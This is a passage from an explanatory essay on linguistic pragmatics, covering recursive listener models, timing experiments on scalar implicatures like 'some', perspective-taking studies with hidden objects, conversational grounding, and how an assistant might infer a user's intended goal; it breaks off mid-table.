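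Suppose two green items are on the map, one 2 steps from the signaller and 6 from the receiver, the other 6 steps from her and 2 from him. If the target were the item near her, walking there herself would earn 8 − 2 = 6 points, while sending him would earn only 8 − 6 = 2. So when she says "green", he should go to the item near him. He can work this out from the map and the points lost by walking, without comparing "green" to other words she might have used. He still has to consider what she would have done if the target were near her, but only once.

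Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We model with an adapted RSA model, whose signaller could also walk but whose receiver interpreted the signal only by reasoning about words. They counted only the trials in which it was best for the receiver to fetch the target. With nine items on the grid, the Imagined We scored 71.5% of the maximum and the RSA model 3.7%, mostly because the RSA signaller gave up. A third model, which divided the work sensibly but chose among true signals at random, scored 19.4%.

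With six items, they also varied the depth of reasoning and the position of a barrier:

| Players | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaller |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined We, shallowest pair | 77.7% | 64.0% |
| RSA, deepest pair | 50.0% | 44.5% |

More layers helped both models, but less than joint planning did. In both, the worst pair was the deepest signaller with a literal receiver, because a signaller who expects subtle reasoning chooses signals that only a receiver who reasons that way would understand.

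All of these players were simulated, and Stacy and colleagues say they still need data from people. They cite one suggestive experiment with 21-month-old children. An adult asked for one of two identical objects, which were equally far from the child but at different distances from the adult. The children fetched the object further from the adult more often when her hands were free than when they were full. With her hands free, she could have taken the nearer one herself.

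The model needs little recursion because it assumes a lot of common ground. Both players know the map and the penalty for each step, and they know that they share a goal. The model reduces the regress of prediction by relying on a situation already evident to both players, as Lewis's account does for the regress of shared knowledge.

### A listener with a fixed limit

*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) describes a more recent model, the Bounded Pragmatic Listener, which is limited in advance to two layers, has imprecise prior beliefs and remembers only a few similar cases. The model is meant to explain who believes false news. The work is still in progress, and Madhyastha compares the model's beliefs with fact-checkers' verdicts but has not tested the model on people.

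Raising the limit from one layer to two left the overall correlation with the verdicts on 5,000 political claims at 0.526. But most of the claims were plain statements, and depth should matter more when a claim reports what somebody else says. For claims of that kind, the average error was 0.45 with no layers, 0.51 with one and 0.34 with two. The one-layer listener took into account that someone had vouched for the claim, but not why. Madhyastha concludes that teaching people a little about sources could make them easier to fool, which goes well beyond the evidence, since no readers took part.

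### Whether stopping early ends the regress

The literal listener interprets words without predicting anyone, so nobody has to make infinitely many predictions before speaking. Whether a few layers give the same answer as infinitely many depends on the game. With "some" and "all", Franke's players reach a fixed point at the first pragmatic listener, so further layers change nothing. With the three faces and α = 1, a listener who stops after one layer assigns the right face a probability of 0.60, and that probability approaches 1 as layers are added. If people were trying to approximate that limit, they would be falling well short of it.

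But a listener has to understand a particular speaker, so the limit isn't necessarily what she should aim for. If he has thought only about a literal listener, one layer is exactly right and ten would make her overconfident. When α is below 1, she may even understand less at the limit than after one layer.

A listener has to be roughly right about where the speaker's reasoning stops, and she can't learn that from the models. The listeners Sikos and colleagues studied seem to have stopped too soon, since they chose the blue boot far less often than the speakers' actual habits warranted. They couldn't have worked out those habits by reasoning further about the speaker, because they could learn how people usually describe boots and mitts only from experience.

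## How quickly listeners draw implicatures

A model with one layer of reasoning can predict people's answers without showing how they reach them. Timing can provide evidence about that process. If the manager has to think about why the assistant said "some" before she can conclude that some reports are unfinished, she should take longer to reach that conclusion than to understand the literal meaning. Psychologists have timed this inference for more than twenty years and still disagree about whether it takes longer.

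### Three accounts of "some"

The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in 2000 that certain words trigger an inference by default. A listener who hears "some" adds "not all" without considering the context or asking why the speaker chose the word. If the context later shows the inference is wrong, the listener cancels it. Levinson thought this speeds up conversation, because pronouncing words is slow and listeners can infer what the speaker would otherwise have to say.

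Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, point out that how much effort automatic inference saves depends on how often listeners have to cancel it. Suppose that adding "not all" automatically takes 1 unit of effort, cancelling it takes 2, and working it out from the context also takes 2. If listeners have to cancel it for one remark in three, the automatic method takes 3 + 2 = 5 units for three remarks, while working out the inference only for the two remarks that call for it takes 4. If they have to cancel it for only one remark in ten, the automatic method takes less effort, at 12 units for ten remarks against 18.

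According to relevance theory, listeners try interpretations in order of ease and stop at the first one that is relevant enough, meaning that its consequences are worth the effort of working them out. The literal meaning of "some" usually comes first, and listeners narrow it to "some but not all" only if the literal meaning isn't relevant enough.

Judith Degen and Michael Tanenhaus defend constraint-based accounts, in which listeners weigh several cues at once, including the exact wording, the topic, and the other words the speaker might have used. On these accounts, neither the literal reading nor the implicature always comes first.

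*Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) describes a study in which Degen collected 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations. People rated how similar each sentence was to a version with "but not all" added after "some". The ratings varied widely. They would have been high throughout if everyone always drew the inference, because the addition would then change little. *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (2019) includes two of the sentences that show why the ratings varied. "But not all" fits easily into a remark about liking to read "some of the philosophy stuff", but makes no sense in "That would take some planning". The inference was stronger, for example, in sentences with "some of the" and when the speaker had already mentioned the things in question.

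Levinson could reply that listeners first add "not all" to every sentence and then cancel it where it doesn't fit. But they would then have to cancel often, which weakens his argument from speed. The accounts also differ in what they predict about time:

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Default | The literal reading takes at least as long as "not all", because the listener has to cancel the inference first |
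| Relevance theory | The literal reading is faster, unless the context has already brought "not all" to mind |
| Constraint-based | Either reading can be fast if the cues agree, and both can be slow if they conflict |

Levinson never worked out predictions about timing himself. Experimenters derived the first one from his theory.

### Stopping at the first relevant reading

Noveck and Sperber illustrate the procedure with a dinner party. Henry is cooking, and Jane comes into the kitchen and says, "Some of the guests have arrived." He might interpret her like this:

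1. He starts with a reading that comes easily: more than one guest is here. This leaves open whether everyone is.
2. He looks for consequences. He should greet the guests and bring out the finger food.
3. If these consequences make the remark worth hearing, he stops. He hasn't ruled out that everyone has come, and may not have thought about it.
4. If he was already wondering whether everyone was here, because the fish should then go in the oven, he goes on and concludes that some guests are still missing.
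5. If he had also asked Jane about this, or knows that she knows it matters to him, he takes her to *mean* that not everyone has come.

Noveck and Sperber call "not all" an implicature only in cases like step 5. They think listeners more often just narrow the meaning of "some" as part of working out what the speaker has said.

Henry can get the wrong reading if he stops at step 3. Suppose Jane thinks he is about to cook the fish and wants him to wait, but he is thinking only about the finger food. He finds a satisfactory reading, stops, and picks up the tray. Ten minutes later he assumes everyone has arrived and puts the fish in the oven.

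Henry followed the procedure correctly. The mistake arose because Jane misjudged which reading would satisfy him. Stopping early is safe only if the speaker has made the intended reading the easiest to reach, which requires a fair idea of what the listener is thinking about. The procedure saves the listener much reasoning about the speaker, but the speaker still has to predict how the listener will interpret her.

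### Elephants and mammals

Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, asked people to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". The sentence is true if "some" allows for "all" and false if it means "not all", so each answer shows which reading the person chose. Noveck and Sperber give the results of the four experiments:

| Experiment | Literal reading | "Not all" reading |
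|---|---|---|
| Participants told which reading to use | About 90% correct, 0.8 seconds | About 60% correct, 1.4 seconds |
| The same, but judging Mary's claim that the sentence is false | About 90% correct, 4 seconds | About 70% correct, nearly 6 seconds |
| Participants free to choose | 40% of answers, 2.7 seconds | 60% of answers, 3.3 seconds |
| Free to choose, with 0.9 seconds to answer | 72% of answers | 28% of answers |
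| Free to choose, with 3 seconds to answer | 56% of answers | 44% of answers |

Mary's claim controls for the possibility that people are simply slower to answer "false". Someone who reads "some" as "not all" has to agree with Mary, yet these answers were still the slower ones. All the results go against the default account. Noveck and Sperber aren't neutral judges of these results, since Noveck ran the experiments and Sperber co-founded the theory that the results support. Unlike the people with more time, AI reasoning models read "some" more literally when they reason for longer, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026).

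But slow answers don't prove a slow inference, because people might infer "not all" at once and then spend longer checking whether it is true. Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, tried to separate the two by controlling when people answered. Participants had to respond within 300 milliseconds of a beep, which sounded at one of eight moments from 27 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds after the last word appeared. Feedback during training had taught one group to take "some" literally and another to take it as "some but not all".

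Bott and colleagues described how accuracy grows with time *t* by the formula

accuracy = λ × (1 − e^(−β(*t* − δ))), for *t* greater than δ

Here δ is the moment when answers first become better than guesses, β is how fast they then improve, and λ is the accuracy people reach with plenty of time. Before δ, accuracy is zero, which means people are guessing. If "not all" were quick to infer but hard to check, λ would be lower for the "not all" group but δ should not be later. But δ was 0.39 seconds for that group and 0.32 for the literal group, and β was more than twice as high for the literal group. At 0.7 seconds, the fitted curves put accuracy at about 2.5 for the literal group and 1.1 for the "not all" group.

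A second experiment compared "some" with "only some", which states the "not all" part outright. Participants eventually judged both kinds of sentence equally well, but when they had to infer "not all", they began to do better than guessing about 120 milliseconds later than with "only some". Because the two sentences have the same meaning on this reading, the delay suggests that the inference itself takes time.

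### Following listeners' eyes

People rarely use language to judge facts about elephants. Huang and Snedeker (2009), in *Online interpretation of scalar quantifiers*, instead recorded where people looked as they followed spoken instructions. In one display, a girl had two of four socks and another girl had all three soccer balls. Participants heard "Point to the girl that has some of the socks". The literal meaning of "some" fits both girls, and "socks" and "soccer balls" begin with the same sounds, so a listener who relies on literal meaning cannot tell which girl is meant until late in the sentence. A listener who infers "not all" from "some" can look at the girl with the socks before hearing the noun.

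Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, report that listeners didn't reliably prefer the right girl until 800 milliseconds after "some" began. When the other girl had nothing, the literal meaning was enough to exclude her, and listeners found the right girl quickly. The delay therefore seemed to come from the inference.

In 2010 Daniel Grodner and colleagues found no such delay. According to Bott and colleagues, Grodner's group attributed the delay in Huang and Snedeker's experiment to its other instructions, which used "two" and "three". If a speaker could have said "two of the socks", "some" is a poor way to describe two socks. When Grodner's group left out the number words and made sure that "some" and "all" sentences became unambiguous at the same point, listeners understood "some" as quickly as "all".

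Degen and Tanenhaus tested the effect of number words more directly in 2015. Participants watched a machine release some of its 13 gumballs and evaluated statements such as "You got some of the gumballs". When other statements used exact numbers, people found "some" less natural for one, two or three gumballs, but not for six to eight. These ratings predicted how quickly people judged the statements. So a slow response to "some" can mean that a better word was available, whichever reading the listener chose.

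Huang and Snedeker defended the claim that implicatures are delayed in their 2018 paper. Listeners looked early at the girl with part of a set when the experiment consistently used "some" for such sets, and late when the descriptions were less predictable. On this view, Grodner's participants were fast because they could work out a description of each girl before the speaker began. Both sides now agree that the other expressions used in an experiment affect how quickly listeners draw the implicature. They disagree about whether the fast cases show ordinary understanding or preparation for a particular task.

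Studies of reading are divided too. Richard Breheny and colleagues found in 2006 that people took longer to read "the class notes or the summary" in a story that suggested "not both" than in one that didn't. But Politzer-Ahles, who tracked readers' eye movements, found little sign that they slowed immediately at "some", and concluded that readers can commit to "not all" quickly. *Some Alternatives?*, which measured brain responses, also found no clear sign of extra effort once it controlled for the demands of the task. It also challenges the evidence for delay from studies in which people judging "Some elephants are mammals" first move the mouse towards "true" and then turn to "false". "No elephants are insects" causes a similar delay, although it doesn't require readers to infer "not all" from "some".

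One possible explanation for the conflict is that negative information takes longer to process. Listeners infer the negative "not all" from "some", but the positive "some" from "not all". If so, only the first inference should be slower than the literal reading. *Polarity and the speed of scalar implicature processing*, a preprint, tested this with 538 people and four pairs of scales. One pair showed the predicted pattern, one showed the reverse, and two showed no effect. A meta-analysis that added earlier studies gave the idea moderate support.

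The results rule out at least the simplest default account, in which listeners always infer "not all" first. They also don't fit an account in which every implicature takes a fixed extra time. A constraint-based account can explain both fast and slow results, but this is weak evidence for it if researchers choose the important cues after seeing the results. The gumball experiments are stronger evidence because Degen and Tanenhaus measured how natural each description was and then used the ratings to predict response times.

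### What a delay can reveal about layers

The extra 120 milliseconds could include more than the time a listener needs to reason about the speaker. She may have to think of the word "all", consider whether the speaker knew enough to use it, and then reject it. Someone who answers "false" to the elephant sentence may even have stopped after the first step, objecting that "all" would have been better without concluding that the speaker meant "not all". Bott and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think their comparison with "only some" counts against it.

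The elephant sentences also give people little reason to think about a speaker's beliefs. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* observes that most experiments of this kind have used situations in which everyone had full information. Unlike the manager with the reports, a participant who already knows that all elephants are mammals doesn't have to decide how much the speaker knows, so her response time doesn't measure how long that decision would take.

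Differences between people create another problem. *Some Differences in Some* found that faster responders were more likely to always take "some" literally, but it warns against concluding that slowness causes the "not all" reading. In an earlier experiment that Huang and Snedeker discuss, participants who chose "not all" were also slower on unrelated sentences, so they may just have been more careful.

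A listener who needs only about a tenth of a second longer to infer "only some" from "some" than to understand an explicit "only some" is unlikely to have worked through a long series of nested beliefs one by one. This is evidence that people don't go through the regress of checking. It doesn't show whether the inference has one layer or three, because people might carry out some steps in parallel or remember the answer from an earlier occasion. It also isn't evidence against the RSA model as a description of the problem.

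### Shortcuts that people learn

Suppose the manager asks the assistant, "Can you print the budget report?" Literally, she is asking whether he is able to print it. He could reason that she knows he can work the printer, so she must want something else, probably for him to print the report. But he has heard requests like this thousands of times, so he goes straight to the printer. Bach and Harnish call such forms standardised. Precedent lets the listener skip the intermediate steps, although he could still supply them if asked to explain.

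The shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer. A technician who has just repaired the printer might use the same words to ask whether it works from the assistant's computer, and the assistant has to notice that the case is unusual before he prints 40 pages. Shortcuts also depend on shared experience. Someone new to the language might answer "Yes, I can" and stay in his chair, so a speaker who relies on the shortcut has to assume that the listener has learned it too.

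People might store "not all" with the word "some" in the same way. Huang and Snedeker (2011) mention this as one reading of Levinson's proposal, and note that many researchers had come to doubt that any well-practised process would cause a measurable delay. The delays found in experiments on "some" are therefore surprising if listeners retrieve a stored answer. Participants in Bott and colleagues' first experiment trained with feedback and then judged at least 240 sentences like the one about elephants, yet those who read "some" as "not all" were still slower on average.

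People may store something more specific than a rule about a word. Huang and Snedeker's listeners were fast when they could prepare a description of each girl in advance. Similarly, the manager may learn that when this assistant says "some of them", he is usually still working on the rest. She can then interpret his remark from memory, and needs to think about his reasons only if something seems different.

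### Alerts that leave something out

People can also fill gaps under time pressure when the speaker is a machine. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to monitor four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and altitudes, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems.

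A voice assistant helped them. For one group, it announced each problem in full and in order, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. For the other, a planner based on the RSA model chose what to say according to what the briefing had told the participant. If she already expected drone 3's battery to fail, the assistant might say only "battery low" and use the saved time to warn her about something else.

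After a shortened alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Someone who relied on the words alone would have managed 29%. By the end of the scene, they had found a correct problem after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. Das and colleagues measured the speed in two ways:

| | Shortened alert | Full alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,697 ms | 2,845 ms |
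| Time to the correct click, from the start of the alert | About 520 ms sooner | |
| Time to the correct click, from the end of the alert | 620 ms later | |

Participants thus seem to have taken about 0.6 seconds to infer what the shortened alerts left out, but the shorter wording saved more than a second. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of shortening, because the planner used shortened alerts for problems that participants already had reason to expect.

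With the planner, participants caught 85.8% of the problems overall, compared with 78.5% with full alerts. The gain came mostly from scenes with little briefing, where the planner raised the rate from 74.5% to 86.0%. Participants didn't report that the planner made the task more demanding, though one complained that partial alerts slowed things down. The study doesn't show that shortening the alerts caused the gain, because the planner also mentioned different problems at different times.

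It also doesn't show that participants reasoned about the assistant. Someone who remembers that drone 3's battery is due to fail can understand "battery low" without wondering why the assistant left out the number. A literal listener with good prior knowledge would often click the same place. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which people drew fewer pragmatic inferences from a message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than a person, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable.

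The experimenters had written the briefings, so the planner, unlike most speakers, had exact information about what each participant had read. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to estimate what its user had noticed and remembered, and a user who didn't know which drone the alert referred to could lose more time than the shorter wording had saved.

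## How quickly listeners allow for what the other person knows

People in conversation have to judge for themselves what the other person knows, unlike the planner in the drone study, and that takes time. A listener could use mutual knowledge from the first word, considering only things both people know about. Or she could start with whichever interpretation comes to mind and use what she knows about the speaker only to correct it. Psychologists have tried to find out which she does by hiding things from the speaker and watching where listeners look.

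### Three candles on a shelf

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated two people on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. One of them, the director, was secretly a research assistant who followed a script telling the other person how to rearrange the objects in the slots. The listener could see into every slot, but covers blocked the director's view of a few.

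In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles. The smallest was in a covered slot, so the director could see only the other two. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of those two, but for the listener the words best fitted the hidden candle. In a control version, the covered slot held a toy monkey instead. The two players had swapped roles for a practice round, so the listener knew what the shelves looked like from the other side.

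The first experiment had 20 listeners:

| | Hidden object fits the words | Hidden object doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 |
| Average time spent looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms |
| Median time until the listener settled on the right object | 2,767 ms | 2,067 ms |
| Trials in which the listener reached for the hidden object | 23% | 0% |

In 17% of trials, the listener picked up the hidden object and moved it. In another 6%, she reached for it but stopped before moving it. In a second experiment, 40 new listeners put the objects into the covered slots themselves and still reached for them in 20% of trials.

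In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), the listeners hid the object in a bag beforehand, so they knew what it was but the director didn't. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that listeners tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, and that 71% of listeners did so at least once in four opportunities.

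The listener only has to remember that the director can't see the candle, which doesn't take deep reasoning. But the experimenters chose words that would mislead anyone who forgot, so the error rates don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary conversation.

### Starting from one's own view

Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes use an *egocentric heuristic*, in which they consider anything that fits the words from their own point of view and use their knowledge of what is shared to correct mistakes. This takes little effort, and any remaining mistakes usually do little harm because the speaker will notice and fix them.

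In 2004 Nicholas Epley and colleagues gave a more general version of the idea, called anchoring and adjustment. People start from their own perspective, which is always available, and move towards the other person's only until the answer seems good enough, so they usually adjust too little. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, note that this explains why people become more egocentric when a second task occupies them, and why their working memory makes a difference.

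The shelf experiments fit this account but don't establish it. In the five seconds before the important instruction, listeners in the second experiment looked more often at shared objects than at hidden ones, so they seemed to be preparing to choose among the shared ones. Keysar and colleagues therefore left open whether knowledge of what is shared plays no part in the first interpretation or makes a hidden object less likely to come to mind without excluding it. They said their experiments couldn't distinguish the two.

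### What an experiment has to hold constant

Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, described the kind of experiment that can separate a listener's use of shared knowledge from use of their own. He once pointed vaguely at a mass of flowers and asked a florist, "How much is that flower?" She immediately quoted the price of a bird of paradise, which stood out from the rest. She may have chosen it because it was conspicuous to both of them and they both knew it. But she would have given the same answer if she had considered only what was conspicuous to her.

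Whatever two people mutually know, each also knows individually, so there is nearly always a simpler explanation, that the listener used only her own knowledge. Keysar argued that to rule this out, an experiment must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common ground. The bird of paradise would have to be equally striking to the florist in every condition, with only her reasons for thinking the customer could see it changing.

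The candle experiment instead varied the object in the covered slot, which was either a candle or a monkey, and the director couldn't see it in either case. This comparison can show that listeners consider objects that only they can see, but it can't measure how much less they consider an object because it is hidden from the speaker. That requires comparing the same object when it is hidden from the speaker and when both people can see it.

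Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, compared shared objects, which both people knew about, with private objects, which only the listener knew about. A private object interfered when it was identical to the one the speaker wanted, but listeners were always more likely to look at a shared object than a private one. Because the two objects were identical, the words fit both equally well, whereas "the small candle" had favoured the private one.

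Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, used size adjectives, which can hint at the object before the listener hears the noun. Suppose the shelves hold a big vase, a small vase, a big box and a small box, and the speaker can't see the small box. People usually call something "big" to distinguish it from something smaller. The speaker sees only one box, so when he says "the big", he probably means the big vase. A listener who ignored his view would have to wait for the noun. Heller and colleagues found that, from the earliest moments, listeners narrowed the possibilities to objects with a size contrast that both people could see. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2008), in *Real-time investigation of referential domains in unscripted conversation*, found that listeners in unscripted conversation also restricted the possibilities early.

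These findings count against the view that listeners consider the speaker's knowledge only to correct mistakes, but they don't show that listeners consider it afresh with each word. If a listener has already turned her attention to the shared objects, as Keysar's listeners had before the instruction, she will look at them early without thinking about the speaker again. That would ease the regress problem, because she could sort the objects once and then forget about the speaker's point of view.

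The experiments also fall short of Keysar's own standard, which was to separate what two people mutually know from what both happen to know. When an object on the shelves is private, the speaker doesn't know about it. So the results show that listeners allow for what the speaker knows, but leave open whether they care if he knows that they know it. Testing that would require a speaker who knows about the object in both conditions and a listener who, in one of them, doesn't know that he does, much as in the stories about the Roxy.

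### Whether the shelves are a fair test

Another objection, which Hawkins and Goodman attribute to Heller and colleagues, is that many of the hidden objects fitted the director's words better than the right object did. "The tape", for example, is a more natural name for a hidden roll of tape than for the cassette the director meant. Hawkins and Goodman had 20 people rate how well the scripted words fitted the objects, and the hidden objects scored at least as high as the right ones.

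Directors might avoid the problem if they can choose their own words. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the 2003 experiment online with 116 pairs, who typed their messages. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 51% of the important trials when directors used the original scripted phrases, but in only 20% when directors wrote their own instructions. The directors didn't know what was behind the covers, but they tended to add detail, such as "the clear audio cassette tape" when they could see only one kind of tape. The better a phrase fitted the right object compared with the hidden one, the fewer mistakes listeners made (a correlation of −0.81). Many of the remaining mistakes involved two hairbrushes so alike that extra detail rarely helped.

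Hawkins and Goodman argued from similar results that the listeners' apparent failures were successes. A listener expects a sensible director to be precise when he knows that she can see things he can't. If he says only "the tape", she picks the object that best fits the word. This explains why she might not check his view, but if she had, she would have seen that he couldn't mean the roll of tape hidden from him, however careless he was. The results show that people rely on each other to be precise, but they don't show that a listener who mistakenly reaches for the roll has taken the director's perspective.

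Listeners also improved with practice, making errors on 43% of first important trials but 30% of fourth ones. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners learn how much care the director is taking and make up for any shortfall by taking more care themselves. But the figures combine the scripted and unscripted pairs, and players were told when they had moved the wrong object, so listeners may just have learned to watch out for the covered slots.

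Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests whether people use their understanding of other minds. A listener could do well just by ignoring covered slots, without thinking about the director. In an experiment in *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, however, adults made more mistakes when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they had to follow an arbitrary rule. If the task required only that they ignore some slots, it is hard to see why the reason for ignoring them should matter.

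### Weighing both views at once

From early on, listeners favour what the speaker can see, but they are still drawn to what he can't. In 2016 Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson proposed that both happen because listeners consider the two perspectives at once and give each a weight.

Let *w* be the weight on the shared view, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a listener can see a cassette, which is shared, and a roll of tape, which is hidden from the speaker. On the shared view, the roll has no chance of being what he means. So the probability she gives it is

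(1 − *w*) × the probability it would have if she considered only her own view

With *w* = 0.5, some invented numbers show how much the wording matters:

| What the speaker says | Probability of the roll on her own view | Probability after weighing both |
|---|---|---|
| "The tape", if both objects fit equally well | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "The tape", if the roll fits four times as well | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "The cassette tape" | 0.10 | 0.05 |

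The first row resembles what Hanna and colleagues found: the listener prefers the shared object, but the private one still interferes. The second row resembles the scripted shelf experiments, and the third resembles what happens when directors choose their own words. A single weight can therefore account for results that had seemed contradictory. Hawkins and colleagues report that giving the two views roughly equal weight matched earlier data better than relying on either alone.

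However, the average can't distinguish a listener who always weighs their own view and the speaker's equally from one who ignores the speaker's view half the time and follows it exactly the other half. Barr (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, argues that simultaneous weighing also seems incompatible with some findings. *Listeners' eyes show spontaneous sensitivity to perspective* provides independent evidence that a listener's own knowledge keeps intruding. Listeners allowed for the speaker's outdated knowledge when only they had seen something move, but what they knew still interfered when they tried to anticipate what the speaker would refer to.

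The original proposal also doesn't explain why people use one weight and not another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people choose it by comparing benefit with effort. In their model, a listener picks the *w* that maximizes

chance of choosing the right object − β × *w*

where β is the cost of attending to the other person's view. If attention costs nothing, she should attend fully. In a simulation with β = 0.1, the best weight was 0.55 for the listener and 0.33 for the speaker.

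How much effort is worthwhile depends on how much the other person makes, so each has to predict the other's effort, and the regress returns. The listener can make less effort if the speaker describes things precisely, and the speaker can be brief if the listener is attentive. The model stops the regress by having each player treat every weight the other might give to a partner's view as equally likely. The evidence that people adjust their effort in this way is incomplete. In an easier game with fewer kinds of object, speakers seemed to give the listener's view nearly full weight, with no sign of a compromise. Hawkins and colleagues think attention may have taken too little effort in that game to matter.

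### Keeping track of differences

That easier game produced another result that is hard to explain with theories built on common ground. 83 pairs saw a grid of shapes, and on some trials curtains hid one or two cells from the speaker. When the target was the only star the speaker could see, the word "star" was enough to identify it for anyone with the same view. Yet speakers used an average of 1.25 more words when there were curtains, mostly to mention the star's colour or texture. When there were no curtains, a second visible star added 0.56 words.

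The speakers were guarding against things that only the listener could see, which by definition aren't common ground. A defender of common ground could reply that the curtains themselves are common ground, since both players know they are there and what they do. But a speaker who uses this fact still has to think about what the listener might see that she can't.

Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, argue that thoughts about what the other person knows are essential to conversation. Someone who tells you she let the dog out assumes you don't already know. The manager asks the assistant about the reports because she thinks he knows something she doesn't. On their theory, each person keeps separate representations of her own perspective and her partner's, and continuously compares them. The comparison yields both what the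 two have in common and where they differ, whereas a record of common ground contains only what they have in common.

The theory can also explain how people name things. Speakers who repeatedly describe an abstract figure to the same partner settle on a shorter and shorter label, such as "the climbing woman". With a new partner they use a longer label, though not as long as their first one. The speaker's representation of the partner could explain why the label gets longer, and the speaker's own memory could explain why it stays shorter than it was at first.

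| Account | Listeners look at and reach for hidden objects | Listeners favour shared objects early | Speakers add detail in case of objects only the listener can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground restricts the search from the start | No | Yes | Only if the curtains count as common ground |
| Start from one's own view, then adjust | Yes | Only if they adjust before the instruction | Yes, if speakers have time to adjust |
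| Weigh both views | Yes | Yes | Only as extended by Hawkins and colleagues |
| Multiple Perspectives Theory | Yes, if one's own view interferes | Yes | Yes |

The last row looks best partly because its theory is the most permissive. Having two representations doesn't determine how strongly each affects a listener at a given moment, so the theory still needs something like a weight. Comparing the two doesn't settle the harder Roxy cases either. When Bob has circled the correction in the newspaper and Ann has seen it, her picture of his knowledge matches her own, because they both know that *Monkey Business* is on. To see that he might still think of the other film, her picture of Bob has to include his picture of her.

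### Finding out by trying

Ann could also just ask her question and clear up any misunderstanding afterwards. Suppose she asks Bob whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. He thinks she hasn't heard about the change, so he asks, "*A Day at the Races*?" She replies, "No, *Monkey Business*. I saw your red circle." "Oh, then yes," says Bob.

Before she spoke, Ann needed to know which film she meant and be ready to listen to Bob's answer. She didn't have to work out what Bob thought she knew, because she could learn that from his reply. Both have now heard the title, and that open, shared event supports every further level in the way Lewis described.

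Repair is also quick. If Ann's first attempt fails one time in ten and each failure takes four seconds to sort out, she spends an average of 0.4 seconds per question on repairs. A check before every question would have to take less time than that to be worthwhile, even if it prevented every mistake.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, build this into their account of what it is to say something to somebody. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence that she has understood. They call this process *grounding*. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Clark and Brennan think Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara was ready to answer it. Grounding ends when both people believe that the listener has understood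 well enough "for current purposes", so two people may settle for much less in gossip than when one is reading out a number for the other to write down.

Speakers can therefore begin before they have found the right words. One man, describing a figure that looked like a skater, said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone that invited his partner to say whether that was enough. Another said that a tree had "uh, uh", and his partner supplied "tentworms". Clark and Brennan explain such cases by a principle of least collaborative effort. They argue that people try to reduce their combined work, and that a rough attempt with some help is often less work than a perfect sentence.

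Grounding seems to start its own regress. If Barbara says "uh huh" to show that she has understood Alan, he should show that he has understood her "uh huh", and so on, as in the generals' problem. Clark and Brennan answer that some evidence of understanding doesn't need a separate reply. Barbara can show that she is following by continuing to look at Alan, or by going on to whatever should come next. When a caller hears the end of a reference number, repeats it, gets a "yes" and says "thanks very much", the thanks both accept the "yes" and move the conversation on. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, a message only confirmed the one before it.

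Clark and Brennan still define success as a mutual belief that the listener has understood. They offer a quick way for people to satisfy themselves that they share this belief, but the evidence people use can mislead them. If Bob had been thinking of *A Day at the Races* and answered, "No, I haven't," his reply would have been a good next turn. Ann would have taken it as a sign that he understood her, and neither would have noticed the mistake.

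A missed implicature can go unnoticed in the same way, since the manager's "okay" doesn't show what she has concluded about the reports. But if she says, "Then I'll move the meeting to Thursday," the assistant can see what she has inferred. If he meant only that he hadn't looked through the whole pile yet, he can tell her before she moves it.

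## Inferring a user's goal from an incomplete instruction

When people misread a request, what they say next often reveals the mistake before it does any harm. An AI assistant may print the wrong report or email it to the board before the user sees that it misunderstood her. Before acting, it therefore has to judge what she probably wants and whether it is sure enough to proceed without asking.

### How likely each goal is

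Suppose the manager types "Print the budget report" to a software assistant. The folder contains a clean draft and a draft with the auditors' comments. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal is

P(goal | instruction, situation) ∝ P(goal | situation) × P(instruction | goal, situation)

The first factor on the right is how likely it is, before she says anything, that someone in her position wants that draft. The second is how likely she would be to use these words if she wanted it.

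Say the two drafts are equally likely beforehand. The manager can call the annotated one either "the budget report" or "the annotated budget report", but she has only the shorter phrase for the clean one. Three assistants would interpret her differently:

| What the assistant assumes | How often she says "the budget report" when she wants the annotated draft | Probability that she wants the clean draft |
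|---|---|---|
| Only the literal meaning of her words matters | Not considered | 0.50 |
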